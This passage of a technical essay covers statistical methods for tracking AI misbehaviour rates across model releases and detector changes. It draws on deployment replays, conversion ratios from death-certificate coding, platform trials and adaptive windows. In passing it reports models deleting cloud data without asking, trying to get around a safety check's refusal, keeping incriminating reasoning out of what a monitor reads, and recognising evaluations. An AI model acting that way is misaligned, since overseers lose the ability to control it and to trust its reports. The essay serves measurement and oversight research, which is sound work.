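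The comparison is sound only if the simulation distorts both models' rates by the same factor. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a case where this may not have held. In the simulation, GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4, but OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused false positives, perhaps more for one model than for the other.

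Repeating the measurement after release also requires the developer to leave the simulation unchanged. OpenAI could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed the simulation substantially before the next report. Improving the simulation makes later results hard to compare with earlier ones, much as improving the detector does.

#### Coding agents

The environment is harder to reproduce for coding agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and servers. The developer can't let an unreleased model repeat those actions on live systems, because it could cause the damage that the simulation is meant to predict. Instead, Williams and colleagues had another AI model produce the tools' responses. They gave that model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool calls and responses, and read-only access to network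 services.

To measure realism, they showed a judge model a real continuation and a simulated one and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time without this extra material and 49.5% of the time with it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from internal coding traffic, its misbehaviour rates were also similar to those in the real traffic. But the original conversation helps less when the new model takes a very different path from the old one, so the simulation may be least realistic where the two models differ most.

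### Variation while one model is in service

Whoever runs the simulation must also choose which weeks to take prefixes from. A long window covers more kinds of conversation and evens out seasonal changes, while recent weeks are probably closer to what the new model will encounter. Williams and colleagues used long windows but later found reasons to prefer recent data. Rates of misbehaviour often changed considerably from week to week while the same model was in service. The median variation was larger within a deployment than between adjacent deployments, but the reverse was true above the 75th percentile.

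Any simple comparison of rates before and after a release can easily mislead, because for many kinds of misbehaviour the difference may be no larger than the changes that occur without a new model. Some of the weekly variation is probably chance. The 200,000 GPT-5 conversations cover about 14 weeks, or roughly 14,000 a week, so a behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear only once or twice a week.

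Williams and colleagues warn that OpenAI also updated the system prompt (instructions the model receives before each conversation) and made other adjustments during these deployments. The model's instructions may therefore have changed while users behaved the same. To isolate the effect of the system prompt, a developer could have one model answer the same prefixes under the old and new prompts. If each model is replayed with its own system prompt, the measured difference combines the effects of the model and the prompt.

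### A fixed grader and a new model

Replay removes the detector from the comparison, but a fixed grader, like a fixed detector, may detect a different share of the new model's failures than of the old model's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay in which GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, continued the same 54,218 internal coding tasks, each with its own system prompt. An AI monitor checked for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged 34 of Astra's answers and 73 of Sol's. If such actions occur independently, the difference of 39 has a standard deviation of about 10, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

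The monitor relies on the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before and between its actions. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there, so the monitor may miss more of Astra's misbehaviour. But if the monitor caught all of Sol's severe actions, it would have to miss more than half of Astra's for the two models to be equally bad. Astra also did better in other tests, where the misbehaviour was easier to see in the model's actions. When a safety check refused a command, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. The improvement is probably real, but it may be smaller than the monitor's results suggest.

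A fixed grader can also make a new model look worse. In one test of destructive actions, GPT-5.6 Sol described its planned deletions more explicitly than earlier models had, which made them easier for a monitor to find. OpenAI notes that this does not necessarily mean the model deleted more.

To correct for such differences, the developer has to measure the grader's recall separately for each model. OpenAI reports that its monitor recognised 97.6% of severe cases in a set of 21 real transcripts and 69% in a set of 63 borderline ones. The company can't infer from these figures how many failures the monitor will miss in a later model, so experts would have to check a sample of that model's answers too.

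The new model may also detect the replay and behave differently. This seems a minor problem for chat. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as real use or tests, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations. The difference is larger for coding. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replayed tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. After excluding every task where either model showed such awareness, OpenAI still found 57% fewer severe flags for Astra. This exclusion could miss tasks where a model recognised the test without mentioning it.

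### Earlier answers and later turns

A prefix usually contains the old model's answers as well as the user's messages. Suppose the old model encouraged a user's delusion for ten turns and the new model writes the eleventh. The replay then measures how well the new model handles a conversation that might never have developed if the new model had written the earlier answers. The replay also doesn't show how the user would have replied to the new model, so it can miss harm that builds up over several turns.

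In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. Their second simulation is also reassuring. Its prefixes contain GPT-5.4's own earlier answers and users' replies to them, and switching to these prefixes never changed a rate by much more than a factor of 2.5. But all these models were successive versions of one chat product, and a model with new tools might attract quite different uses. Another reason for caution is that answers encouraging emotional dependence on the model were three times as common as forecast, and one would expect dependence to develop over many turns. Older prefixes alone could not explain a factor of three, so the environment must also have contributed to that error.

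### Rare failures

OpenAI's research summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), puts the method's limit at about one failure in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the prefixes most likely to cause trouble and then correcting for the bias, which again means using inverse-probability weights.

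Suppose the developer replays every prefix that a risk score marks as dangerous and 1% of the rest. Each violation that follows a prefix from the 1% sample then counts as 100. These weights are easier to manage than the weights for reviewed outputs, because the developer chooses the prefixes before either model answers. Each prefix therefore has the same inclusion probability for both models, and retraining can't change it. The estimates can still be very noisy if the risk score reflects what made the old model fail, because many of the new model's failures may then follow prefixes with low scores.

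### Public conversations as fixed prompts

Researchers outside the company can't see its private conversations, so OpenAI also tested the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that volunteers shared in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final answer for 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts based on these answers differed from the observed rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic.

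WildChat's prompts never change, so a developer could use the same set to compare models at every release. There is moderate evidence that it ranks models correctly. Misbehaviour rates on WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models. For each kind of misbehaviour, they ranked the models once by their rates on WildChat and once by their rates in real use, and found an average rank correlation of 0.57.

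The forecast rates are less reliable. Although 95% of the forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the observed rate, the errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as false statements about tools. That isn't surprising, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and few involve the tools that current models use.

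Outside researchers usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. When Sheahan and Carroll withheld it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A final answer often gives no sign of the model's uncertainty.

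## Linking flag counts from different detector versions

Weighted estimates require inclusion probabilities, which old records often lack. A developer may have kept only a monthly count of the flagged outputs that experts confirmed, with no random baseline sample. The developer can't estimate prevalence from these counts, but can still try to make the series consistent by estimating what the old counts would have been had the new detector been running all along. In the running example, that means comparing 1,000 confirmed violations in month one with 900 in month two.

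### Scoring the same outputs twice

The most direct method is to run both detectors over one batch of stored outputs and compare the number of violations each one flags:

conversion ratio = confirmed violations that the new detector flags / confirmed violations that the old detector flags

The developer then multiplies the old counts by this ratio. If a month's outputs still exist, experts could instead review a new random sample of them and estimate that month's prevalence directly. Conversion is mainly useful for months whose outputs the developer has deleted, since the developer can calculate the ratio from one month of saved outputs and apply it to all the others.

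Statisticians who track causes of death have the same problem. They classify deaths by the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which has had a new revision about every ten years since 1900. The United States switched from the ninth revision, ICD-9, to the tenth, ICD-10, for deaths from 1999 onwards. To measure the effect, the National Center for Health Statistics took death certificates from 1996, already coded under ICD-9, and coded them again under ICD-10. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, give the first results, from 1.85 million certificates, or 80% of that year's deaths:

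| Cause of death | Deaths under ICD-9 | Deaths under ICD-10 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septicemia (blood poisoning) | 17,791 | 21,258 | 1.1949 |
| Influenza and pneumonia | 72,371 | 50,526 | 0.6982 |
| Melanoma | 6,139 | 5,941 | 0.9677 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 19,121 | 29,707 | 1.5536 |

The new rules more often classify pneumonia as a consequence of another illness on the certificate, so fewer deaths count as pneumonia deaths. Official deaths from influenza and pneumonia fell by 30.7% between 1998 and 1999, from 91,871 to 63,686. Multiplying the 1998 figure by 0.6982 to adjust for the new rules gives 64,144, which makes the fall 0.7%.

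The ratio measures only the net effect. Kidney cancer had a ratio of 1, with 9,521 deaths under each revision, but some deaths may have left the category while an equal number entered it. Two detectors with a ratio of 1 may likewise catch different violations.

Both counts must also use the same definition. Miniño and Anderson warn in *Documentation for the Public Use Multiple Cause of Death File* against dividing deaths in a new "accidents" category by deaths in an old category that also included adverse effects of medical care. A developer who changed the reviewers' guidelines along with the detector would make the same mistake by comparing old verdicts with new ones.

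Using raw flags instead of confirmed violations would also be a mistake. If each detector flagged 10,000 of the old model's outputs, the ratio of raw flags would be 1, even though the new detector finds 1,800 violations among those outputs and the old one finds 1,000.

Confirming violations takes expert time. Experts have already read everything the old detector flagged in month one, but they may have up to 9,000 newly flagged outputs to read. They could read a random tenth of these and count each violation they find as ten. They would find about 80 violations, which gives a ratio of 1.8, with a standard error of about 0.09 if violations occur independently.

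The uncertainty in the ratio carries over to every count the developer converts. Anderson and colleagues give a formula that, for small errors, reduces to

(relative error of converted count)² = (relative error of old count)² + (relative error of ratio)²

If an earlier month's count of 1,000 confirmed violations has a relative error of about 3% and the ratio has a relative error of about 5%, the converted count of 1,800 has a relative error of about 6%. Averaging many converted months reduces only the error from the monthly counts, because all the months share the same error in the ratio. For rare violations, the ratio's error may be too large for the ratio to be useful. The mortality study generally left out ratios based on fewer than 20 deaths under either revision.

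### Estimating the break from the series itself

Even a ratio close to 1 can matter when the underlying trend is slow. *The Joinpoint-Jump and Joinpoint-Comparability Ratio Model for Trend Analysis*, by Chen, Zeichner and colleagues, shows this with the joinpoint model, which US cancer statisticians use to describe trends. The model consists of straight lines joined end to end, usually on a logarithmic scale, so each line represents a constant percentage change per year. The analyst estimates the number of lines and where they meet from the data.

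Without an adjustment for the change of codes, the death rate from septicemia appeared to rise by 9.95% a year from 1996 to 2000. After the rates before 1999 were multiplied by 1.1949, the rise was 2.77% a year from 1995 to 2002.

Without conversion, the melanoma death rate looked flat from 1992 to 2014, but after applying the ratio of 0.9677, it rose by 0.30% a year until 2010 and then fell by 1.43% a year. A one-off drop of about 3% is enough to cancel eleven years of growth at 0.3% a year.

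If nobody has coded the same cases twice, an analyst can try to estimate the break from the series. The joinpoint-jump model adds one term to the usual model:

log(rate in year x) = connected straight lines + λ × J(x) + error

J(x) is 0 before the change of codes and 1 afterwards. The analyst supplies the date of the change and estimates λ together with the slopes of the lines. The conversion ratio is then e^λ.

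For septicemia, this method gave a ratio of 1.2542 (standard error 0.032), compared with 1.1949 from double coding. For melanoma, it gave 0.9444 (standard error 0.0116), compared with 0.9677. Both gaps are about two standard errors. In the third example, a change in the rules for staging breast cancer, the method also estimated a larger break than double coding did, but the difference was well within the margin of error. The method's estimates seem roughly right, but three examples are too few to rule out a tendency to overestimate the break.

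Chen and colleagues warn that the estimate can fail to separate a jump from a change in slope if the two occur close together, and that noise in the series may hide a small jump. They see an advantage in the jump model when a published ratio may not suit a particular group, such as one state's residents, because the model uses that group's own data.

The method assumes that the true death rate can start to rise or fall faster at any time but does not jump on the day the codes change. The whole jump on that day therefore counts as an effect of the code change. This assumption is reasonable for most causes of death. For example, the number of people dying of septicemia is unlikely to rise by a fifth overnight.

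It is not reasonable when a developer releases a new model on the day the detector changes. If the running example continued for years at 1,000 confirmed violations a month before the release and 900 after it, the joinpoint-jump model would estimate a ratio of 0.9. Converting the old counts would turn each 1,000 into 900, and the developer would conclude that the new model was no better than the old one. In fact the new detector catches 1.8 times as many of the old model's violations, and the new model makes half as many violations. The jump is the product of the two effects:

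1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9

As with any log in which model and detector always change together, more months would only make the 0.9 more precise.

The developer could avoid this by changing the detector and the model a few months apart and fitting a separate jump for each. Chen and colleagues regard fitting more than one jump as a simple extension, though it increases the risk of confusing jumps with slopes. The sizes of the jumps would still depend on which change came first. They would be 1.8 for the detector and 0.5 for the model if the detector changed first, but 3.46 and 0.26 if the model did.

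### A different ratio for each model

Double scoring does not require a continuous trend, because both detectors score the same outputs. It does require the ratio to be the same for the outputs in the batch as for the outputs whose counts the developer wants to convert. In the running example, the two models give very different ratios:

| Outputs that both detectors score | Old detector | New detector | Ratio | Month one, converted | Implied fall to 900 |
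|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model's | 1,000 | 1,800 | 1.80 | 1,800 | 50% |
| New model's | 260 | 900 | 3.46 | 3,462 | 74% |

The correct ratio for month one is 1.80, because the old model produced that month's outputs. The other ratio gives 3,462 detections, which is impossible because the old model made only 2,000 violations. But a developer who has only flag counts doesn't know the true number of violations, so they would have no reason to reject the figure.

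The wrong ratio is also easier to obtain, because it needs no further expert review. A developer who has deleted the old model's outputs may be able to calculate only 3.46.

The ratios differ because the models make different kinds of violations. The new detector catches the same number of X violations as the old one and nine times as many Y violations. Y violations are 10% of what the old detector catches from the old model, but 31% of what it catches from the new model. The overall ratio is the average of 1 and 9, weighted by these shares:

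old model: 90% × 1 + 10% × 9 = 1.8

new model: 69% × 1 + 31% × 9 = 3.46 (before rounding the shares)

No single conversion factor works for both models. A factor of 1.8 would convert the 260 to 468 instead of 900, and a factor of 3.46 would convert month one's 1,000 to 3,462 instead of 1,800. Unequal ratios also indicate the kind of interaction between model and detector that matters for detector quality.

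The mortality study has a real example of this problem. ICD-9 coded a death as presenile dementia if the certificate mentioned "Alzheimer's-type dementia". ICD-10 codes nearly all such deaths as Alzheimer's disease, which produced the ratio of 1.5536. Doctors then began reporting this kind of dementia more often. Between 1996 and 1998, deaths coded as presenile dementia rose from 11,877 to 15,672, while those coded as Alzheimer's disease rose only from 21,397 to 22,725. Anderson and colleagues calculate that the ratio was probably at least 1.69 for 1998 and could have reached 1.8 or 1.9 by 1999.

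The codes had not changed between 1996 and 1998. The ratio rose because the deaths that ICD-9 put in another category had become more common, just as Y violations make up a larger share of the new model's violations. An analyst who applied the 1996 ratio to 1998 would have estimated about 35,300 deaths from Alzheimer's disease, about 3,100 fewer than with the higher ratio. This underestimate would have made deaths appear to rise suddenly in 1999.

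Ratios can also differ between groups in the same year. The CDC, the US public health agency, cautions that a national ratio may not suit a group defined by age, race or sex, because different groups die of different causes. For the same reason, a ratio that a developer measures on ordinary chat may be wrong for coding agents.

If the old records list violations by type, the developer can convert each type separately. Month one's 900 X and 100 Y detections become 900 × 1 + 100 × 9 = 1,800, and the new model's 180 and 80 become 180 × 1 + 80 × 9 = 900. Both totals are correct. This method works as long as each detector's catch rate within a type stays the same.

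Checking for unequal ratios is fairly easy if outputs from both models are stored. The old detector misses 44% of the violations that the new detector flags in the old model's outputs, and 71% of those it flags in the new model's. If experts have read everything that either detector flags, the difference is about 13 standard errors, and it would still be about four with a tenth of the traffic. A developer who finds such a difference and has no record of types should publish the series with a visible break between its two parts.

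Running both detectors for a long time gives the best evidence on whether the ratio of their flag counts is stable. US cancer registries made a similar comparison when they changed their staging rules, coding every case from 1998 to 2014 under both systems. For breast cancer that had spread to distant parts of the body, the ratio of the two counts averaged 0.81 over those 17 years, with a standard deviation of only about 0.02. A developer could run both detectors from a few months before a model's release until a few months after it to see whether the ratio changed at the release.

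### Carrying an old value forward

Double scoring corrects for changes in the detector but not for changes in what users ask. A method from *platform trials* could correct for both. A platform trial compares several treatments with one control group, usually patients on a placebo or standard care, and new treatments can join while the trial is running. When a treatment joins late, many control patients have already been through the trial. Including them would make the comparison more precise, but their results may differ from those of current control patients because, for example, standard care has improved or different people now enrol.

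Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues (2021), in *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls*, study a correction that uses a treatment already in the trial. Let C₁ and C₂ be the control group's average results before and after the new treatment joins, and let A₁ and A₂ be the earlier treatment's averages in the same two periods. The estimate of the control group's current result is

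(1 − ρ) × C₂ + ρ × [C₁ + (A₂ − A₁)]

The part in square brackets adds the change in the earlier treatment's result to the old control result. If patients on that treatment did two points better in the second period, the method assumes that control patients would have done two points better too. The weight ρ depends on the numbers of patients and makes the estimate as precise as possible. It also equals the fraction by which the variance falls compared with using current control patients alone.

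If the trial assigns equal numbers to the control group and the earlier treatment in each period, the weight is

ρ = 1/2 × n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ is the number of old control patients and n₂ the number of current ones. In the worked case n₁ and n₂ are equal, so ρ is 1/4 and the variance falls by 25%. Recruiting a third more current control patients would have the same effect. However many old patients there are, the reduction stays below one half. The correction relies on A₂, which comes from as many current patients as C₂ and is just as noisy.

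The estimate is biased when the two groups' trends differ:

bias = ρ × (change in the earlier treatment's result − change in the control group's result)

In simulations by Bofill Roig and colleagues with yes-or-no outcomes, unequal trends raised the false positive rate from the intended 2.5% to more than 10% in the worst cases. Allowing the earlier treatment to have its own trend removes this bias, but it also gives the old control patients no weight, so including their data has no benefit. Krotka, Posch and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical modeling to adjust for time trends in adaptive platform trials*, propose a compromise that treats differences between trends as random variation around zero. They expect it to reduce the bias but not always remove it.

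The assumption can fail in practice. *Two approaches to analyze platform trials incorporating non-concurrent controls* (Bofill Roig, König and colleagues, 2022) mentions the prostate cancer trial STAMPEDE, in which a test rejected the hypothesis that a treatment's effect was the same when measured against old and current control patients. The paper adds that most trials are too small to detect such a difference unless it is very large.

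Whether trends are equal also depends on whether change is measured as a difference or a ratio. In the running example, a developer might adjust month one's count of 1,000 using both detectors' counts on the new model's outputs. Adding the difference, 900 − 260 = 640, gives 1,640, while multiplying by the ratio, 900/260, gives 3,462. The correct count is 1,800. The difference comes closer because the new detector's gain is entirely in Y violations, whose number changed little between the two models. With another mix of violations, the ratio might have been the better choice.

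### What could serve as the common measurement

For an AI model, the nearest equivalent of a treatment that runs through both periods is an old version that keeps serving some traffic. If the developer in the running example kept the old model on a random 5% of month two's traffic, that model would produce 50,000 outputs, and the new detector would flag about 90 of them as violations, or 1,800 per million. The rise from 1,000 to 1,800 per million would include the effects of the new detector and any change in users' prompts.

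The developer could compare the new model's 900 per million with the old model's 1,800, without using the old counts. The estimated fall would be 50%, but with only 90 violations from the old model, a typical 95% interval would run from 38% to 60%.

A second model in service could make the estimate more precise. Suppose a smaller model produced a million outputs in each month, and experts confirmed 600 flagged violations in month one and 1,080 in month two. This count also rose by a factor of 1.8, so multiplying the old model's earlier count of 1,000 by this factor gives 1,800 again. The platform-trial formula, applied to the logarithms of the counts, would give this figure a weight of about 76% and cut the standard error of the old model's current count from about 10.5% to 5.2%. The variance can fall by more than half here because the smaller model has far more traffic in month two than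 the old model.

But the smaller model might make a different mix of violations. If its 600 detections in month one were 500 of type X and 100 of type Y, the new detector would find 1,400 in month two. The developer would carry the 1,000 forward to about 2,330, and the combined estimate would be about 2,200 instead of 1,800. The new model's improvement would appear to be 59% instead of 50%. A test comparing the carried-forward figure with the old model's current count would fail to detect the discrepancy about 40% of the time.

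The developer should choose at random which users stay on the old version, because users who ask to keep it and business customers who are slow to upgrade probably differ from the rest. But randomisation doesn't guarantee equal trends. In vaccine trials, a new variant of the virus can weaken one vaccine more than another. Similarly, users may discover a prompt that gets around one model's safeguards and not the other's. The old version's trend would then not show how the new model's violations had changed.

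Keeping the old version in service also exposes some users to a worse model. In the example, the 50,000 outputs would contain about 100 violations instead of the 50 the new model would have made. If that is unacceptable, the developer can have the old model answer a sample of current prompts, without showing the answers to anyone, and run the new detector on those answers. The results would still reflect changes in what users ask, but this method has the usual limits of a replay.

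## Separate estimates for each period, and how far back to pool

A developer who knows the inclusion probabilities can follow prevalence over time with a *time-stratified estimate*, a separate figure for each period that uses only that period's reviewed cases. This requires neither a replay nor a conversion ratio. The weighted estimates of 2,000 violations for month one and 1,000 for month two are an example. The developer starts a new period at every model release, detector update and threshold change, and applies the usual inverse-probability weights within each period.

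The developer combines periods only afterwards, and only for a stated target:

combined estimate = sum over periods g of W_g × estimated prevalence in g

W_g is the share of the target population that comes from period g. If the target is everything users saw over the two months, each month has a share of one half. If the target is the new model's current behaviour, month two has a share of 1 and month one has a share of 0.

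### Where to cut

A model release changes the outputs, so an estimate for a period that spans a release combines outputs from two models. A detector update changes only each output's probability of being selected for review, and correct weights already account for that. The developer can therefore pool the periods before and after a detector update if the model stayed the same. Estimating them separately first is still a useful check, because a sudden jump in the weighted estimates on the day of the update suggests that some of the recorded probabilities are wrong.

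The detector determines the weights, but an estimate for a single detector version can still combine two models with different violation rates. This would happen if a new detector started on the first day of a month and a new model replaced the old one halfway through. If the old model made 1,000 violations in 500,000 outputs and the new model made 500 in another 500,000, their rates would be 2,000 and 1,000 per million. The combined estimate would be 1,500 per million, which matches neither model, even though every weight was correct. If the detector had run for eleven months with the old model and one with the new, the estimate would be about 1,917 per million, and the improvement would hardly show.

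If the developer releases a model gradually, the old and new versions serve users at the same time, so dates are not enough to separate their outputs. It is safer to log the exact model version and system prompt with each output and group outputs by those.

### The cost in precision

Separate estimates are usually noisier than pooled ones. In the running example, the estimate of 2,000 violations in month one has a standard error of 315, and the estimate of 1,000 in month two has a standard error of 99.5. Pooling four months like the second, with the same model and detector, would reduce the relative error from 10% to 5%. But the four GPT-5 versions that Williams and colleagues studied were all in service within a span of eight months, so a model may be out of service before the developer has a precise estimate for it.

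A worse problem in short periods is that the random sample often contains no unflagged violations. In one week of month two, the new model makes about 250 violations, of which the detector flags 225. The 1% random sample includes any of the other 25 in only about one week in five. In the remaining weeks the estimate is 225, and the usual formula gives a standard error of zero for the unflagged part. That is badly misleading, because a sample with no unflagged violations is compatible with as many as 367 of them at the 95% level. The interval for such a week should run from 225 to about 590.

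Dividing the data into short periods doesn't make longer-term figures any worse, though. The four weekly estimates add up to exactly the monthly estimate, with the same standard error. The developer can therefore start a new period wherever something might have changed, and publish figures only for spans long enough to give reliable estimates.

### Stratifying within a period

Choosing the reviewed cases better can recover some of the lost precision. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine two standard techniques. They divide a batch of cases into groups, or strata, and give each stratum a share of the labels in proportion to its size. Within each stratum, they draw cases with a probability that depends on a risk score:

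estimate = sum over strata j of w_j × [average of y(o) × p_j(o) / q_j(o) over the cases labelled in j]

Here w_j is the stratum's share of all cases, p_j(o) is the chance of drawing case o if every case in the stratum were equally likely, and q_j(o) is the chance actually used.

One test used 342,035 cases from a real industrial classifier with an error rate of 0.44%, stratified by model version and predicted class. With 500 labels, combining strata and scores gave a mean squared error 6.3 times smaller than random sampling, compared with 4.2 times for scores alone and 2.6 for strata alone. With 2,500 labels, the combined method did about as well as scores alone (4.5 and 4.9 times smaller, respectively, a difference well within the margin of error). The strata seem to help most when labels are scarce. They also protect against a poor score. On a small breast cancer dataset, sampling by score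 alone did slightly worse than random sampling, while the combined method did 1.65 times better.

These experiments are stronger evidence than the paper's theorem comparing the method with sampling by score alone. The proof assumes that the average weighted value in each stratum equals the stratum's error rate, which is generally true only if the scores leave each stratum's share of the labels unchanged. If using the scores to move labels between strata would have improved the estimate, fixing the shares can make it worse, as happened on a dataset of handwritten digits.

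Proportional shares also work better for estimating an overall error rate than for estimating each version's rate. A version released to 2% of users would get 10 of the 500 labels. A developer who wants to know how that version behaves should give it many more labels, and use the 2% only to weight its error rate when computing the overall rate.

### Refreshing a standing sample

Some reviewed sets are used for more than one period, such as the prompts a developer replays at every release. A set that never changes gradually stops resembling what users ask, but replacing all of it means paying for a new set of labels.

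Astrakhantsev, Chittajallu and colleagues (2022) worked on this problem at Microsoft, where reviewers judge Bing's search results for a sample of queries. In their *stable* sampling, each query gets a permanent random number, and the sample is the 1,000 queries with the highest numbers. When the log moves forward a month, queries that have disappeared drop out and new ones get numbers, so the sample is always a random sample of the current log. To make popular queries more likely to be selected, the program raises each random number u to the power 1/w, where w is how often the query occurs, and ranks the queries by the result.

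*Semi-stable* sampling also gives a chosen fraction of queries new random numbers each month, because engineers who tune a system against the same queries for long enough will get good scores on those queries only. When each monthly sample was drawn from the preceding twelve months of image searches, consecutive samples shared 94% of their queries under stable sampling, 85% with a 10% refresh, and 0.24% when drawn independently.

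A replay set can use the same scheme, but it saves fewer labels because every answer from the new model needs a fresh verdict, and only the verdicts on the old model's answers can be reused. Astrakhantsev and colleagues also point out that nobody can use the labelled queries for training, because any of them may return in a later sample. A developer who trains the next model on violations found in the replay set would break this rule.

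The permanent numbers also let the developer enlarge a review sample of live traffic and keep every verdict already made. For example, a program can hash each output's identifier to get its number and send the outputs with the lowest 1% of numbers to review. The developer can later raise the limit to 2%.

### Pooling over recent months

A model's outputs can drift while it remains in service because users' prompts change. This drift has no release date, so the developer has to decide how many recent months to average. Suppose the new model's violations rise by 20 a month and each monthly estimate has a standard error of 99.5. Using the latest month alone gives a typical error of 99.5. The average of the last four months has a standard error of about 50 but lags behind the current number by 30, for a typical error of 58. A twelve-month average lags by 110, which makes its typical error 114,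 worse than using the latest month alone.

Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, give the general rule for steady drift. If each period supplies one observation and the true mean moves by at most Δ per period, the error of an average over the last k periods is at most about

(k − 1) × Δ + 1 / √k

ignoring constants and logarithms. The first part is bias and grows with k, while the second is sampling error and shrinks. The sum is smallest near k = (2Δ)^(−2/3), so the best window is of order Δ^(−2/3) and its error is of order Δ^(1/3). A drift of 0.001 per period gives a window of about 63 periods, and a drift one eighth as fast gives a window four times as long. *SCAN* (2026), on detecting change points, derives the same power in a setting where the bias of a window of length w is w/T. The best window there is of order T^(2/3), up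 to logarithms.

Two papers offer alternatives to a flat average. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives older periods less weight instead of cutting them off, using a mixture of equal weights, extra weight on the latest period and exponentially decaying weights. In *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Baby, Tang and colleagues (2025) use wavelets to break a series into components at different time scales, then discard those small enough to be noise. Their method can follow a trend that would force a flat average to use a very short window. Both approaches need a series in which the drift is visible, which a random sample that finds one violation a month hardly provides.

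### The adaptive rolling window

The best window depends on Δ, which the developer doesn't know. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, showed that an algorithm can do almost as well without knowing Δ as with it. Huang and Wang (2023), in *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity*, lengthen the window step by step and keep the longest window that does not perform significantly worse than any shorter window on that shorter window's data. In their study of emergency visits in New York, staffing decisions that used data from more than six months earlier cost twice as much as decisions based on the previous week's data.

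Han and colleagues apply a similar idea to estimating a mean, such as an error rate. Let B be the number of observations in the last k periods and M the distance between the smallest and largest values an observation can take. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the k-period average is at most the sum of two parts:

bias(k) = largest difference between the current mean and the mean of any period in the window

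sampling error(k) = σ × √(2 log(2/δ) / B) + 2M log(2/δ) / (3B)

The last term, the *range term*, guards against rare, extreme values that the sample may have missed. Neither part is computable as it stands, because the true means and the standard deviation σ are unknown. The procedure therefore works with estimates:

1. For each window, replace σ with the standard deviation in the sample. To allow for the error this introduces, the range term rises to 8M log(2/δ) / (3(B − 1)), about four times as much.
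2. Estimate the bias of each window by comparing its average with that of every shorter window. From each difference, subtract the sampling errors of both windows, and count whatever is left above zero. The estimated bias is the largest of these remainders.
3. Choose the window with the smallest sum of estimated bias and estimated sampling error.

The theorem is that, with high probability, the chosen window's error is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest bound any window could achieve. If the mean had been constant for the last K periods and very different before, the procedure would do about as well as if K were known in advance. Under steady drift, it achieves the Δ^(1/3) error without needing Δ as an input.

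The adaptive rule works well in practice when data are plentiful. In tests that used the windows to choose between prediction models, it was always close to the best fixed window, although the best fixed window varied greatly. For apartment prices in Dubai, which changed abruptly, its mean squared error was 0.071, compared with 0.069 for a four-month window and 0.095 for all past data. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to choose a model and its training window together. On US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016, the extended method's forecasts explained a 0.049 share of the variation in returns, 14% more than with the best fixed window.

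### Rare violations with large weights

Violations are a much harder case because most observations are zero and a few are very large. The procedure averages observations, so the developer first has to multiply each weighted verdict by 19,900 / 1,000,000 to make the average over the 19,900 reviewed outputs equal the month's prevalence. A flagged violation has a weight of 1 and becomes 0.0199, while a violation from the random sample has a weight of 100 and becomes 1.99, which is therefore M.

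At 95% confidence, the computable range term for one month is 8 × 1.99 × log(40) / (3 × 19,899), or about 0.001, which is as large as month two's prevalence. The next table shows the calculation for a typical sample, in violations per million outputs.

| | Month two alone | Both months |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Sampling error, first term | 283 | 454 |
| Sampling error, range term | 984 | 492 |
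| Estimated bias | 0 | 0 |
| Sum that the procedure minimises | 1,267 | 946 |

The two estimates differ by 500, but the procedure counts a difference as bias only if it exceeds 1,267 + 946 = 2,213. It therefore detects no bias and pools both months, even though the true number of violations halved between them. The procedure would have dropped month one only if that month had had about 6,000 violations, six times as many as month two.

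None of this contradicts the theorem, because with the constants written out, its guarantee in this example allows an error of about 17,500 violations when the true number is 1,000. The experts have read all the flagged cases, so the developer could apply the bound to the random sample alone, but the range term would still be 984 violations per month, since it is always about 9.8 times the largest weight.

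Han and colleagues set M to zero in their experiments, which removes the range term. With M at zero and their other setting (δ = 0.1), the procedure would correctly choose month two alone, but only because the better detector came second, as with precision weighting. If the detectors came in the opposite order, the sampling errors would be 667 for month two alone and 379 for both months, and the procedure would pool the two months despite the same halving.

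### Keeping the months apart

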